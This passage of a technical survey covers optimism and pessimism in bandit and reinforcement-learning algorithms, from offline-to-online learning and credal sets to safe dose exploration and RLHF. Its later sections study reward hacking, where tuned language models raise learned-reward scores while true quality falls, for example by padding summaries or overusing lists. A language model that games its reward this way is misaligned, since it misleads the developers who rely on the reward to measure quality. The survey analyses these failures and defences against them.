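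The experiment also shows why testing on the log can't replace trying the models. The table gives each model's prediction error, where lower is better.

| Model | Error on held-out logged data | Error on a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (old) | 0.666 | 0.394 |
| Model 3 | 0.566 | 0.640 |
| Model 8 | 0.648 | 0.388 |

The log contained only advertisements that the old model had picked. Model 3 looked best on this log, and Model 8 looked worse than every other new model, although Model 8 was the best of all eight on the random sample. Choosing a model by its error on the log gave lower rewards than the other methods in every case.

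### Extending the budget to linear features

Chandak, Kitamura and Tan (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits*, apply the same budget when arms share d features. Their key step is to show that the pessimist's arm falls short of the logging policy by at most order d/√n, regardless of the number of arms. The constants are large, so with 20 features and a 5 percent chance of failure, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 takes about 2.5 million logged observations.

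Their simulations used 100 arms, 20 features and 100 logged observations of inferior arms. The algorithm's regret stayed close to the pessimist's over 1,000 rounds, and over 8,000 rounds it came to grow as slowly as the optimist's. When the log included the best arm, the pessimist did best.

### Preparing a pool of policies

For robots and other problems with many steps, an agent can instead prepare several policies offline and choose among them once the real task is known. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with a method called HiP3. The agent uses the log to train a set of neural networks that predict rewards and next states. It then trains policies to have high predicted return and low uncertainty in the predictions, and keeps up to 100 that balance these two aims differently.

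The paper calls the policies at the high-return end optimistic, but they don't receive a bonus for uncertainty, so they are closer to greedy policies than to optimistic ones as defined earlier.

To see whether the best balance depends on the task, the researchers took one policy from each end of the range and trained both for another 100,000 steps on the original task and on a version with stronger gravity, more friction, added noise and different rewards. Scores again run from 0 (random) to 100 (expert).

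| Robot and log | Original task: high-return | Original task: cautious | Changed task: high-return | Changed task: cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, random behaviour | 48.4 | 56.1 | 57.6 | 12.8 |
| Half-cheetah, a learner's records | 56.2 | 85.9 | 54.5 | 53.0 |
| Hopper, random behaviour | 45.7 | 100.6 | 74.2 | 31.6 |
| Hopper, a learner's records | 78.6 | 102.2 | 86.5 | 37.7 |
| Average | 57.2 | 86.2 | 68.2 | 33.8 |

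The cautious policy scored higher every time on the original task and lower every time on the changed one, though in one case by only 1.5 points. This is probably because it keeps to behaviour that the old data support, which helps only while those data still describe the task. Four pairs of policies on two simulated robots are limited evidence for a general rule.

HiP3 can be used without knowing in advance which case applies. It runs each policy once on the new task, keeps the best five, and uses an optimistic linear bandit algorithm to pick one of them at every step, based on the robot's current state. It continues training only the chosen policy.

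Across 12 datasets, HiP3 averaged 88.6 on the original tasks and 77.3 on the changed ones. The next-best method in the main comparison, a model-based method that learned from scratch without the log, averaged 71.9 and 59.4. On the original tasks, conservative methods still scored highest on all three logs that contained expert behaviour, as the theory of coverage would suggest.

HiP3 tries 100 policies for up to 500 steps each, and the paper doesn't count these steps in the 100,000-step training budget. This gives HiP3 up to 50,000 extra steps in the comparison, but they don't explain most of its lead. When the agent ranked the policies from existing data instead, its average on four changed tasks fell only from 82.1 to 78.4.

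Unlike OTO, HiP3 has no guarantee against doing worse than the old policy. Its score dropped by an average of 12.7 points early in training on four changed tasks and by 7.9 on the original versions. Recovery took about 12,000 steps or more in half of the 24 runs and 38,000 in the slowest.

### When the old data or the model class mislead

OTO treats every arm separately, so it can't have a wrong model class in the sense of the earlier sections. But it assumes that each arm's rewards have the same distribution in the log and after deployment. Suppose A's true value has fallen from 0.60 to 0.30. The agent never reduces an arm's lower value, so it continues to credit each pull of A with at least 0.50, and A remains the pessimist's choice. The budget then allows exploration based on rewards that the agent never earned.

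An agent can't solve this simply by checking whether the old data are still valid. *Leveraging (Biased) Information* (Cheung and Lyu, 2024) compares two situations with identical logs that show arm 1 to be better. Arm 1 is still better in the first situation, but in the second arm 2 has improved and is now the best. An agent that saves much exploration in the first situation must rarely try arm 2, so it discovers the change too late in the second. For example, if the original gap between the arms is T^(−1/4), an agent whose regret in the first situation is lower than ordinary optimism's by a factor of some power of T has regret of at least order T^(3/4) in the second. Ordinary optimism without the log guarantees regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

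The agent can safely use the old data if it knows a limit V on how far each arm's mean reward has moved. Cheung and Lyu's algorithm computes two upper bounds on each mean and uses the lower one. The first comes from the new data alone, and the second comes from all the data, with an extra bonus of V times the fraction that is old. If an interval from n pulls has width 1/√n and V = 0.05, even an unlimited log stops helping with an arm after roughly 400 new pulls, because the new data alone then give an equally narrow interval. Without a limit on the change, the algorithm uses only the new data.

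Chandak and colleagues also assume that nothing has changed, and they add the assumption that rewards are exactly linear in the features. If they aren't, the budget can fail with either the pessimist or the optimist. In the factory example, the pessimist's supposedly safe choice was often the worst speed, whose lower value was well above its true mean. In the dose example, the optimist never tried the best dose, and a larger budget would only have let it spend more time on the other two.

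HiP3 depends on its neural networks to predict both returns and their own uncertainty. If they all make the same mistake, even its most cautious policy may rely on it. The paper acknowledges that the balances HiP3 prepares offline may not match reality when the models are badly biased. When the researchers trained the networks less thoroughly, the average score on four changed tasks fell from 82.1 to 39.2. HiP3 still has some protection against a changed world because it discards the log after offline training, retrains its networks on new data and chooses among its policies by the rewards they actually earn.

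## Can an agent be optimistic about some things and pessimistic about others?

OTO switches between an optimistic and a pessimistic arm from one round to the next. An agent can also be optimistic about one kind of uncertainty and pessimistic about another in a single choice. Optimism suits uncertainty that the agent can remove by collecting data, but not uncertainty that will remain however much it learns, such as how other people will react to its choices.

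### A bandit with unpredictable prices

Suppose a farmer plants one of two seed varieties each season. Each variety comes up with a fixed but unknown probability, and a crop that fails earns 0. If variety A comes up, it earns 1 or 0.4, depending on market prices, which may follow any pattern. Variety B sells under contract and always earns 0.5 if it comes up. The farmer can learn how often a variety comes up by planting it repeatedly, but can't reliably predict the next price from past ones.

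Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, models problems like this with a credal set for each arm. A hypothesis h gives each arm x a set h(x) of possible outcome distributions. In each round an imaginary adversary sees the agent's arm and picks any distribution from that arm's set. The agent values an arm by the worst member of its set, as Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms recommend, but it is optimistic about which hypothesis is true. It picks the arm with the largest value of

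max over plausible h of (min over P in h(x) of the expected reward under P).

Suppose A has come up in 90 of 100 seasons and B in 3 of 4. If we allow a margin of 1/√n on either side of the observed frequency, where n is the number of seasons observed, A's probability of coming up lies between 0.80 and 1.00, and B's between 0.25 and 1.00.

| Attitude | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
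| Optimistic about seeds and prices | 1.00 × 1 = 1.00 | 1.00 × 0.5 = 0.50 | A |
| Pessimistic about seeds and prices | 0.80 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | A |
| Optimistic about seeds, pessimistic about prices | 1.00 × 0.4 = 0.40 | 1.00 × 0.5 = 0.50 | B |

If the true probabilities are 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B, A earns at least 0.36 on average and B earns 0.40. Only the agent with mixed attitudes picks B, the variety with the better worst case. If B's probability were 0.6 instead, that agent would go back to A after about 25 seasons of B.

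### Regret against the value of a game

The agent and the adversary are playing a zero-sum game. Its value, V*, is the highest expected reward that the agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis. Regret over T rounds is

T × V* − expected total reward.

In the farmer's problem, V* is 0.40. If prices are high every season, A earns 0.90 and B still earns only 0.40, but a farmer who always plants B has no regret by this measure. Kosoy accepts this weaker benchmark to allow the adversary any pattern of behaviour.

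The benchmark rises if the model class contains a more informative hypothesis that is also true. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that several hypotheses can be true at once, and an agent with low regret on all of them earns about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. If the farmer's class also includes the true hypothesis that prices are high with probability 0.9 each season, the agent has to earn about 0.85 per season to keep its regret low.

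*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives a simple algorithm that shows why optimism works here. For each arm, the agent keeps a set of average outcomes that it thinks the adversary can produce. The sets start small, which makes the arms' worst cases look better than they are. For a block of n rounds, the agent plays the arm with the best worst case, and it then averages the outcomes.

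1. If the average lies in the arm's set, the agent has earned at least the worst case it calculated. This is at least V*, up to an error of order 1/√n per round.
2. If the average lies outside the set, the agent may have lost an amount of order n, but it enlarges its sets to include what it saw. This can happen only about log n times.

The regret is therefore of order n log n + T/√n, which is about T^(2/3) with blocks of length T^(2/3). A refined version ends a block as soon as the outcomes look wrong, which reduces the regret to order √T. Over a million rounds, this lowers the regret from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The agent only has to detect whether it is doing worse than expected and doesn't need to learn what the adversary is doing.

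### The conditions behind the bound

Kosoy's original algorithm has regret of order

(R/S) D_Z² D_W^(5/6) √T + D_Z² C,

up to logarithms. D_Z is the number of parameters that describe a hypothesis, D_W the number of constraints that it places on each arm's outcomes, and C the range of the rewards. R measures how unevenly the constraints respond to the parameters. S is small when the constraints only just touch the set of possible outcomes. In the farmer's problem R is at most 8, S is 1, D_Z is 3 and D_W is 1, so the main term is about 72√T before constants. This is below T only after about 5,000 rounds.

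The theorem requires that each credal set depend only on the expected outcome, that the parameters enter the constraints linearly, and that the reward be a convex function of the outcome that doesn't change too steeply. The constraints must also be equalities, such as "A comes up with probability 0.9", rather than inequalities, such as "A earns at least 0.36 on average". Kosoy proves that in one family of problems, whose arms are the points of a sphere in D dimensions, regret is at least of order T^((D−3)/(D−1)) as the constraints approach inequalities, which is T^0.9 when D = 21.

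With only two arms, the farmer doesn't need this theory. Exp3, a standard algorithm for rewards that an adversary chooses, also has regret of order √T, even against the best fixed arm. Credal sets help when there are too many arms to try. In Kosoy's example, a city chooses among infinitely many timings for its traffic lights, but the problem has only two unknown parameters. The expected number of leisure trips is constant, but drivers switch unpredictably between the beach and the cinema, and a slight change in timing may change their behaviour abruptly.

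Computation is another limit. Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm runs in polynomial time when the set of arms and the set of outcomes are both balls and the reward is linear. They prove that the problem becomes NP-hard if the set of outcomes is instead a simplex, the shape formed by the probability distributions over finitely many results.

### A weaker form of realizability

A credal set can cover a world that no precise model in the agent's class describes. The farmer's prices might depend on the decisions of thousands of traders, some of whom watch what the farmer plants. No model the farmer could compute would give the right probability every season, but the credal set always contains it. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot that models objects with fixed probabilities and people with sets of probabilities.

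The agent still needs at least one hypothesis whose constraints hold in every round. If the soil wears out and B's probability of coming up falls from 0.8 to 0.5, every hypothesis in the farmer's class is false and the guarantee no longer applies. A designer can always make a hypothesis true by widening its credal sets, but this lowers the value it guarantees, down to nothing for the hypothesis that anything can happen.

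The dose example shows that widening a hypothesis can remove a loss from the measured regret without preventing it. The line through 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0 is within 0.2 of all three true means, so a hypothesis that allows deviations of up to 0.2 is true. Its worst cases are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for the low, medium and high doses. An agent that settles on the high dose then has zero regret against the game's value, although the medium dose would still earn 0.1 more per round. Kosoy's bound also doesn't cover these bands, because they are inequalities.

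### Experiments with infra-Bayesian agents

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, extends Bayesian updating to sets of distributions. When an observation rules out some futures, the agent records the value they would have had, so its later choices stay consistent with its original plan. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*.

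In Aryal and colleagues' simplest test, arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 does so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. Both probabilities may change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks arm 2, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4 per round. On average, it gets at most 0.3 less per round than the better arm would give. A Bayesian agent whose prior favours arm 1 can get 0.5 less. But a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior also picks arm 2, as they acknowledge.

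Their "trap bandit" involves some learning, because the agent doesn't know which of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and which with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the arm with the higher probability also occasionally gives a loss of 1,000. The reported losses imply that this has a 1 percent chance of happening per pull and that each run lasts 100 pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm is more likely to give the reward, but assumes the worst about whether the world is risky.

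| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior chance of a risky world | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 65% | 610 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 64.5% | 595 | 950 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

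In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent does exactly as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds it typically pulls the worse arm 99 times out of 100. Going by the medians, it beats a Bayesian with a 1 percent prior if more than about 6 percent of worlds are risky.

Aryal and colleagues call the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior misspecified, but its model class contains the true world, so the experiment tests a bad prior rather than a missing model. The infra-Bayesian agent also acts greedily on its worst-case values, so it lacks the optimism about hypotheses that Kosoy's bound depends on.

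They also tried Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box based on its forecast of the agent's choice. The agent chose the better option at every level of predictor accuracy, but it knew the full rules, so it had nothing to learn. The implementation handles only stateless problems with finitely many outcomes and few hypotheses.

### Exploring for a policy that survives the worst case

Many developers train an agent in a simulator and deploy it in a world that behaves differently. A robust Markov decision process represents this difference with a set of transition models centered on the simulator's. A policy's robust value is its lowest expected total reward over the set. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2025) defines regret as the gap between the best robust value and the robust value of the agent's policy, summed over episodes. The agent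 acts only in the simulator, so this regret measures how far its policies' worst-case performance falls short of the best possible, rather than how much reward it loses in training.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) combines pessimism about the deployment world with optimism about the simulator. Suppose that in 90 percent of simulator trials an action led to a state worth 1, and in the rest it led to a state worth 0. If the uncertainty set allows up to 0.2 of the probability to shift between states (ρ = 0.2), the worst-case value is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The agent then adds a bonus for its limited data, say 0.05, and plans with a value of 0.75. More simulation shrinks the bonus but not the deduction of 0.2.

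Optimism isn't always enough. If the set of models allows for a wet floor but the simulated warehouse never has one, the agent can't practise on a wet floor and so can't learn which action is best there. Lu and colleagues prove that in such cases every algorithm has regret of at least order ρHK over K episodes of H steps.

They avoid this by assuming that the worst state has a value of zero, like a crash that ends the task. The agent then has nothing to learn about that state, and its regret is of order √K. Larger uncertainty sets also make learning easier, because the worst case can send the agent to the worst state with probability ρ at every step, so robust values differ between states by at most 1/ρ. With H = 20 and ρ = 0.2, the agent needs about a quarter of the episodes that ordinary reinforcement learning needs, before constants and logarithms.

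*Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings* (Ghosh, Atia and Wang, 2025) drops the assumption about the worst state by measuring the distance between models with the chi-squared or Kullback–Leibler divergence. The resulting sets exclude any transition that never occurs in the simulator, so the method avoids the wet-floor problem without solving it. For chi-squared sets, the algorithm nearly matches the best possible rate. For Kullback–Leibler sets, the bound contains a factor of exp(2H²), which is about 10⁸⁷ for ten steps. Ghosh and colleagues note that robust training guarantees performance only if the deployment world lies in the set.

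Appel and Kosoy's agent learns directly from a world where an adversary picks the transitions, without knowing in advance the sets the adversary picks from. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and total rewards of at most 1 per episode, its regret over T episodes is of order H√(S³AT). For 10 steps, 20 states and 4 actions, this bound guarantees nothing before about 3 million episodes. The algorithm also isn't computationally efficient.

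### Upper values for reward, lower values for safety

An agent may also have to keep some quantity within a limit while it learns. Safe bandit algorithms use a pessimistic estimate of that quantity to decide which actions are allowed, and an optimistic estimate of the reward to choose among them.

Suppose an agent adjusts a drug dose in steps of 1 mg. The safety margin is how far expected side effects are below the permitted level, so a negative margin is a violation. The agent assumes that the margin changes by at most 0.1 per mg, and it starts from a safe dose of 2 mg. It counts a dose x as safe if some tested dose x′ satisfies

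lower value of the margin at x′ − 0.1 × |x − x′| ≥ 0.

Suppose the true margin starts at 0.40 and falls by 0.05 per mg, and testing a dose gives an interval of width 0.05 for its margin. If we ignore sampling error, the safe set grows as follows.

| Highest dose tested | True margin | Lower value | Highest dose counted as safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mg | 0.30 | 0.25 | 4 mg |
| 4 mg | 0.20 | 0.15 | 5 mg |
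| 5 mg | 0.15 | 0.10 | 6 mg |
| 6 mg | 0.10 | 0.05 | 6 mg |

The agent stops at 6 mg, although doses up to 8 mg are within the limit. It also can't reach a safe range that lies beyond an unsafe one. If it is optimistic about reward, it may not even get to 6 mg. When 3 mg has the highest upper value among the doses it is allowed to try, the agent stays there and never finds out whether a higher dose is both safe and better. So it sometimes has to test the edge of the safe set just to gain information.

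The guarantee depends on the assumed limit of 0.1 per mg. Suppose the body stops clearing the drug above 3 mg, so that the margin is 0.30 at 2 mg, 0.25 at 3 mg and −0.20 at 4 mg. The agent tests 2 mg, counts 4 mg as safe and may try it next. More data at 2 mg wouldn't prevent this, because the interval there is correct and the error is in the assumption used to extend it to 4 mg. Testing 4 mg would reveal the error but harm the patient.

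If the agent knows that the true margin is within ε of some function in its class, it can subtract 2ε from the left side of the rule, one ε for each of the two doses. With ε = 0.05, testing 2 mg extends the safe set only to 3 mg. In the example with the sudden drop, ε is at least 0.175, and the safe set never grows beyond 2 mg. An allowance large enough to prevent the harm therefore also prevents all exploration, unless the agent has another source of information, such as a mentor.

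When actions have lasting effects, the agent must also avoid safe states that inevitably lead to unsafe ones. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) calls it an open problem to explore in a way that guarantees stability, safety and efficient learning together.

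## Does pessimism about learned rewards protect language models from over-optimisation?

In the drug example, the agent could measure the side effects of each dose it tested. Developers can't directly measure how good a language model's answers are, so they learn the reward from human judgments. Raters compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developers fit a neural network, called a reward model, that tends to give the preferred responses higher scores. They then tune the language model to write responses that score well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

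In bandit terms, each possible response is an arm, and the reward model estimates its value. Past some point in tuning, the reward model's score often keeps rising while the true quality of the responses falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

The simplest case is best-of-N, in which the language model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested this with a small language model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent at N = 512. A larger N produces more unusual responses, including some that the reward model badly overrates.

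Collecting more comparisons of the original language model's responses may not help. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the reward model usually cannot represent the true human reward exactly. Even with unlimited data, the developer gets the reward model that best fits the original model's responses, which is generally not the one that best fits the tuned model's responses.

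### Turning uncertainty into a lower score

Developers usually tune the language model to maximise the objective from the analysis of misspecified optimism,

expected reward − KL(π, π_ref)/η,

where π_ref is now the language model before tuning. A pessimist can lower the reward wherever an ensemble of several reward models disagrees.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the common pessimistic rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary that replaces the distribution of possible rewards r for a response with a worse one, and pays 1/η for each unit of KL divergence between the two. The response's value is then

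−(1/η) log E[exp(−ηr)],

where E averages over the original distribution. As η approaches zero, this becomes the mean of the ensemble's scores. As η grows without limit, it becomes the minimum. If the possible rewards follow a bell curve with variance σ², it equals

mean − ησ²/2.

Reversing both minus signs in the general formula gives an optimistic value, which for a bell curve is mean + ησ²/2.

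Suppose eight of ten reward models give a suspicious response a score of 2 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 1.4, the minimum is −1 and the sample variance is 1.6.

| η | General formula | Mean − ησ²/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| 10 | −0.84 | −6.60 |

If all ten models give a second response a score of 1, the mean ranks the suspicious response higher, but both pessimistic formulas rank the second one higher once η reaches 1. At η = 10, the variance rule gives the suspicious response a value far below any model's score for it, because those scores don't follow a bell curve.

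The formula doesn't determine how pessimistic to be. Hahami and colleagues use the same η for the adversary and the language model's penalty, for simplicity, they say. The variance is also hard to estimate from a small ensemble. With five members, the typical error is about 70 percent.

The same idea works without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, and the resulting model implies a reward for every response. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains an ensemble this way and uses the lowest implied reward.

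### Staying close to the reference model

The KL penalty is a form of pessimism, like the earlier penalties for departing from the logged policy. Hong and colleagues point out that it may fail when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few responses are scored far too high. With η = 1, overestimating a response's reward by 20 points multiplies its probability by about 485 million before rescaling.

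Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, make the penalty stronger for responses whose reward is more uncertain. For each of seven combinations of language model and reward source, they trained 80 models with this penalty and 80 with the ordinary one. The average reward was about the same with both, but the results varied less with the new penalty. The share of runs that ended up worse than the original model fell from 29 to 5 percent in the combination with an ensemble of ten reward models, but only from 48 to 41 percent in another.

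In six of the seven combinations, however, the "true" reward was the midpoint of the range from which the noisy reward came. Those experiments test protection against noise, because the noisy reward had no bias for the language model to exploit. The new penalty was also stronger overall wherever that range was wider than about 3.5 points out of 100, which may explain part of the difference.

Ackermann and colleagues instead correct the reward model as tuning proceeds, by refitting it to the old comparisons with more weight on responses that the current language model is likely to write. On a summarisation task, with a larger reward model used in place of human judges, two refits raised the win rate against the dataset's summaries from 62.9 to 73.6 percent. Adjusting the strength of the ordinary KL penalty did not raise it as much.

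Most of the gain may come simply from measuring the KL penalty relative to the latest model instead of the original one. The weights may add little, because the method flattens them so much that a weight of one million becomes about 1.014. In a separate single run, ordinary tuning won 59.6 percent of comparisons. Changing the reference model alone raised this to 67.5 percent, and the full method reached 68.6 percent with one refit and 71.7 percent with two.

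### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Coste and colleagues (2023) reported that ensembles were effective against over-optimisation in experiments with synthetic preference labels. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a more negative conclusion with human labels. They pretrained five networks from different random seeds and turned each into five reward models. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. But when scoring the same 16 responses, two models from different pretrained networks gave the top score to different ones more than half the time.

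Averaging five reward models helped, especially when each came from a different pretrained network. In best-of-N summarisation with the largest ensembles, summaries chosen using different pretrained networks beat the original model's 90 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent for an ensemble that shared one pretrained network and 85.3 percent for a single reward model. Taking the minimum of the models' rewards was generally worse than the other ways of combining them.

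But Eisenstein and colleagues also found five reward hacks that persisted with an ensemble. Lists appeared in about 8 percent of the responses in a chat assistant's preference data, but in about 50 percent of the assistant's responses after tuning on the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was little disagreement to penalise.

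Shared errors limit how much averaging reward models can help. Suppose each model's error has variance 1 and any two errors have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging five models lowers the error variance to 0.6, and no number of models can lower it below 0.5. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement measures only the part of the error that averaging cancels. The shared part remains in the average, where a search for high scores can exploit it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the tuned model approaches the one best for the ensemble's long-run mean reward, whether or not that mean is biased. Like the factory's penalty, the ensemble's penalty can vanish while the bias remains.

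*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) provides more recent evidence for this. Several language models judged another model's solutions, and their combined verdict served as its reward. Accuracy on GSM8K rose at first, then fell while the combined reward kept rising, as also happened with a single judge.

### Penalising unfamiliar responses

Yu and colleagues penalise unfamiliarity instead of disagreement. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, then subtract a multiple of the network's prediction error from the reward model's score. This error is large on unusual responses. Optimistic exploration methods often add the same kind of error to the reward as a bonus.

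The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8K and two harder benchmarks. The second network had trained only on responses to GSM8K problems.

| Benchmark | Reward alone, best N | Reward alone, N = 512 | Reward minus penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

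With the penalty, accuracy on GSM8K fell 1.5 points from its peak instead of 7.7. On BigBench-Hard, it still fell 7.5 points. More surprisingly, on both harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model's score and picking the most typical response (last column) did better than combining the score with the penalty. There, the penalty helped mainly by outweighing a poor reward model's scores.

This penalty can catch an error that all reward models share, provided the response is unusual, but not a bias that affects typical responses.

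### Optimism when people can label new responses

A developer who can keep asking raters for comparisons is no longer limited to a fixed dataset. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) argues that a fixed set of comparisons makes poor use of expensive feedback, because it can't adapt to what the developer still needs to learn. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) gives an optimistic procedure that repeats four steps:

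1. The current language model and the previous version each write a response to a prompt.
2. A rater picks the better one.
3. The developer refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far.
4. The developer adds a bonus for uncertainty to the scores and updates the language model to suit them.

If the reward model scores lists too highly, the language model writes more of them, and raters can then mark them down. This correction fails if the raters share the error, for instance because they prefer long answers regardless of quality.

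*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) notes that using an ensemble to estimate uncertainty for an exploration bonus adds computation to training. The bonus may also be unnecessary, since *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that sampling without one can be efficient. The KL penalty keeps a greedy agent from abandoning a good response for ever. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the tuned model gives every response at least e^(−η) times its original probability, where a larger η means a weaker penalty. That factor is 37 percent for η = 1 but only about 0.005 percent for η = 10, so with a weak penalty the agent may rarely try a response that it underrates.

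### A learnable problem on which the minimum fails

Pessimism can fail even when the class contains the true reward. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies a learner that sees labelled responses and must then pick an acceptable response to a new prompt. Acceptable responses have reward 1 and all others have reward 0.

Their example has infinitely many prompts, each with the same two possible responses, A and B. At every prompt except one, A is acceptable and B may or may not be. At the exceptional prompt, the roles are reversed. The learner knows all this, but not which prompt is exceptional.

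Suppose the learner has not yet found the exceptional prompt and receives a new prompt with both responses available. The reward functions that fit its data allow the following.

| Exceptional prompt | Reward of A | Reward of B |
|---|---|---|
| Some other prompt | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| This prompt | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Minimum over both cases | 0 | 0 |

A pessimist that takes the minimum for each response gives both a value of 0, so it has no reason to prefer either. Yet the problem is easy, because a learner that picks A at every new prompt can be wrong at only one prompt in the infinite set. If the learner has seen both responses labelled at 100 randomly drawn prompts, the chance that the next prompt is the exception and was not among those 100 is below 0.4 percent, however common each prompt is.

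The minimum fails because it is taken separately for each response, like the penalties in pessimistic value iteration. A pessimistic method that compared whole policies would succeed. With 1,000 equally likely prompts, "always pick A" earns at least 0.999 on average under every reward function in the class, while "always pick B" might earn almost nothing.

Hanneke and colleagues solve the general problem with a learner that learns to compare responses in pairs and picks the candidate with the most wins. They prove that a class is learnable exactly when there is a limit to how many pairs can have their winners assigned in every possible combination. In the example, the limit is one because B can be the only acceptable response at just one prompt.

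They also give a class on which the minimum works. Responses have a fixed order, and at each prompt all responses up to some unknown point are acceptable. If the candidates include at least one acceptable response, the earliest candidate must be acceptable, and a pessimistic learner that uses this fact picks it. A learner that first fits a 0-or-1 reward function and then maximises it can fail on the same class.

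### More conservative training, more reward hacking?

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in the workshop paper *Pessimism's Paradox* that caution in offline training can backfire once online tuning begins. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with DPO at three strengths of the penalty for diverging from the reference model. They then tuned each version online against the average score of three small reward models and tracked its accuracy on GSM8K.

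The measure of damage divides the score and the accuracy by their starting values, then adds up the gap whenever the score's ratio is higher. The total was 31 with the weakest penalty, 43 with the middle one and 146 with the strongest.

These are three settings of one model, and three unrelated numbers would come out in increasing order one time in six. The same setting also affected the strength of the KL penalty during online tuning, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of offline training.

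Sahoo and colleagues' explanation is that conservative training makes responses less varied, which makes the reward models less certain about them, and online tuning then exploits that uncertainty. Disagreement among the reward models did rise with the penalty, from 1.80 to 2.09, but the entropy of the model's outputs, a measure of their randomness, was nearly the same at all three settings. The most conservative model's responses were also the closest to the reward models' training data, although the paper's conclusion still attributes the result to responses outside that data. The explanation requires entropy to fall as the penalty rises, but the proof in the appendix shows it rising.

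The damage figures are doubtful too. The gap was negative most of the time, so accuracy had grown more than the score relative to their starting values. At the weakest penalty, the gap reached about −3 million. The formula gives numbers of that size if measured accuracy starts at zero, because it then divides by a tiny constant. Any later correct answer would make the gap very negative and count as no damage, so the weakest penalty could have a low damage total however much reward hacking occurred.

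## What stance should a deployed agent take when its model may be wrong?

Most guarantees for optimism assume that an agent can recover from any mistake. But a deployed agent's mistakes may do permanent damage, so it needs some reason to think an action is safe before trying it.

### Mistakes that end the experiment

If each of 50 untried actions has an independent 2 percent chance of being ruinous, an agent that tries them all survives with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36.

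Ordinary regret bounds don't account for this danger. Regret of order √T over 10,000 rounds is about 100, or 0.01 per round, which is good if the losses are small and separate. But if that average comes from a 1 percent chance of ruin in each round, the agent will almost certainly be ruined. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore study an agent that maximises the product of its chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round, instead of the sum of its rewards.

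A longer horizon doesn't make the risk worthwhile either. Suppose a known action earns 0.5 per round, while an untried one has a 10 percent chance of earning 0.6 per round and a 2 percent chance of ending all future reward. Otherwise, the agent returns to the known action. With T rounds left, the expected gain from trying the new action is 0.1 × 0.1 × T and the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.5 × T. Both equal 0.01T, so they balance at every horizon, whereas in the earlier offline-to-online example exploration became worthwhile once enough rounds remained.

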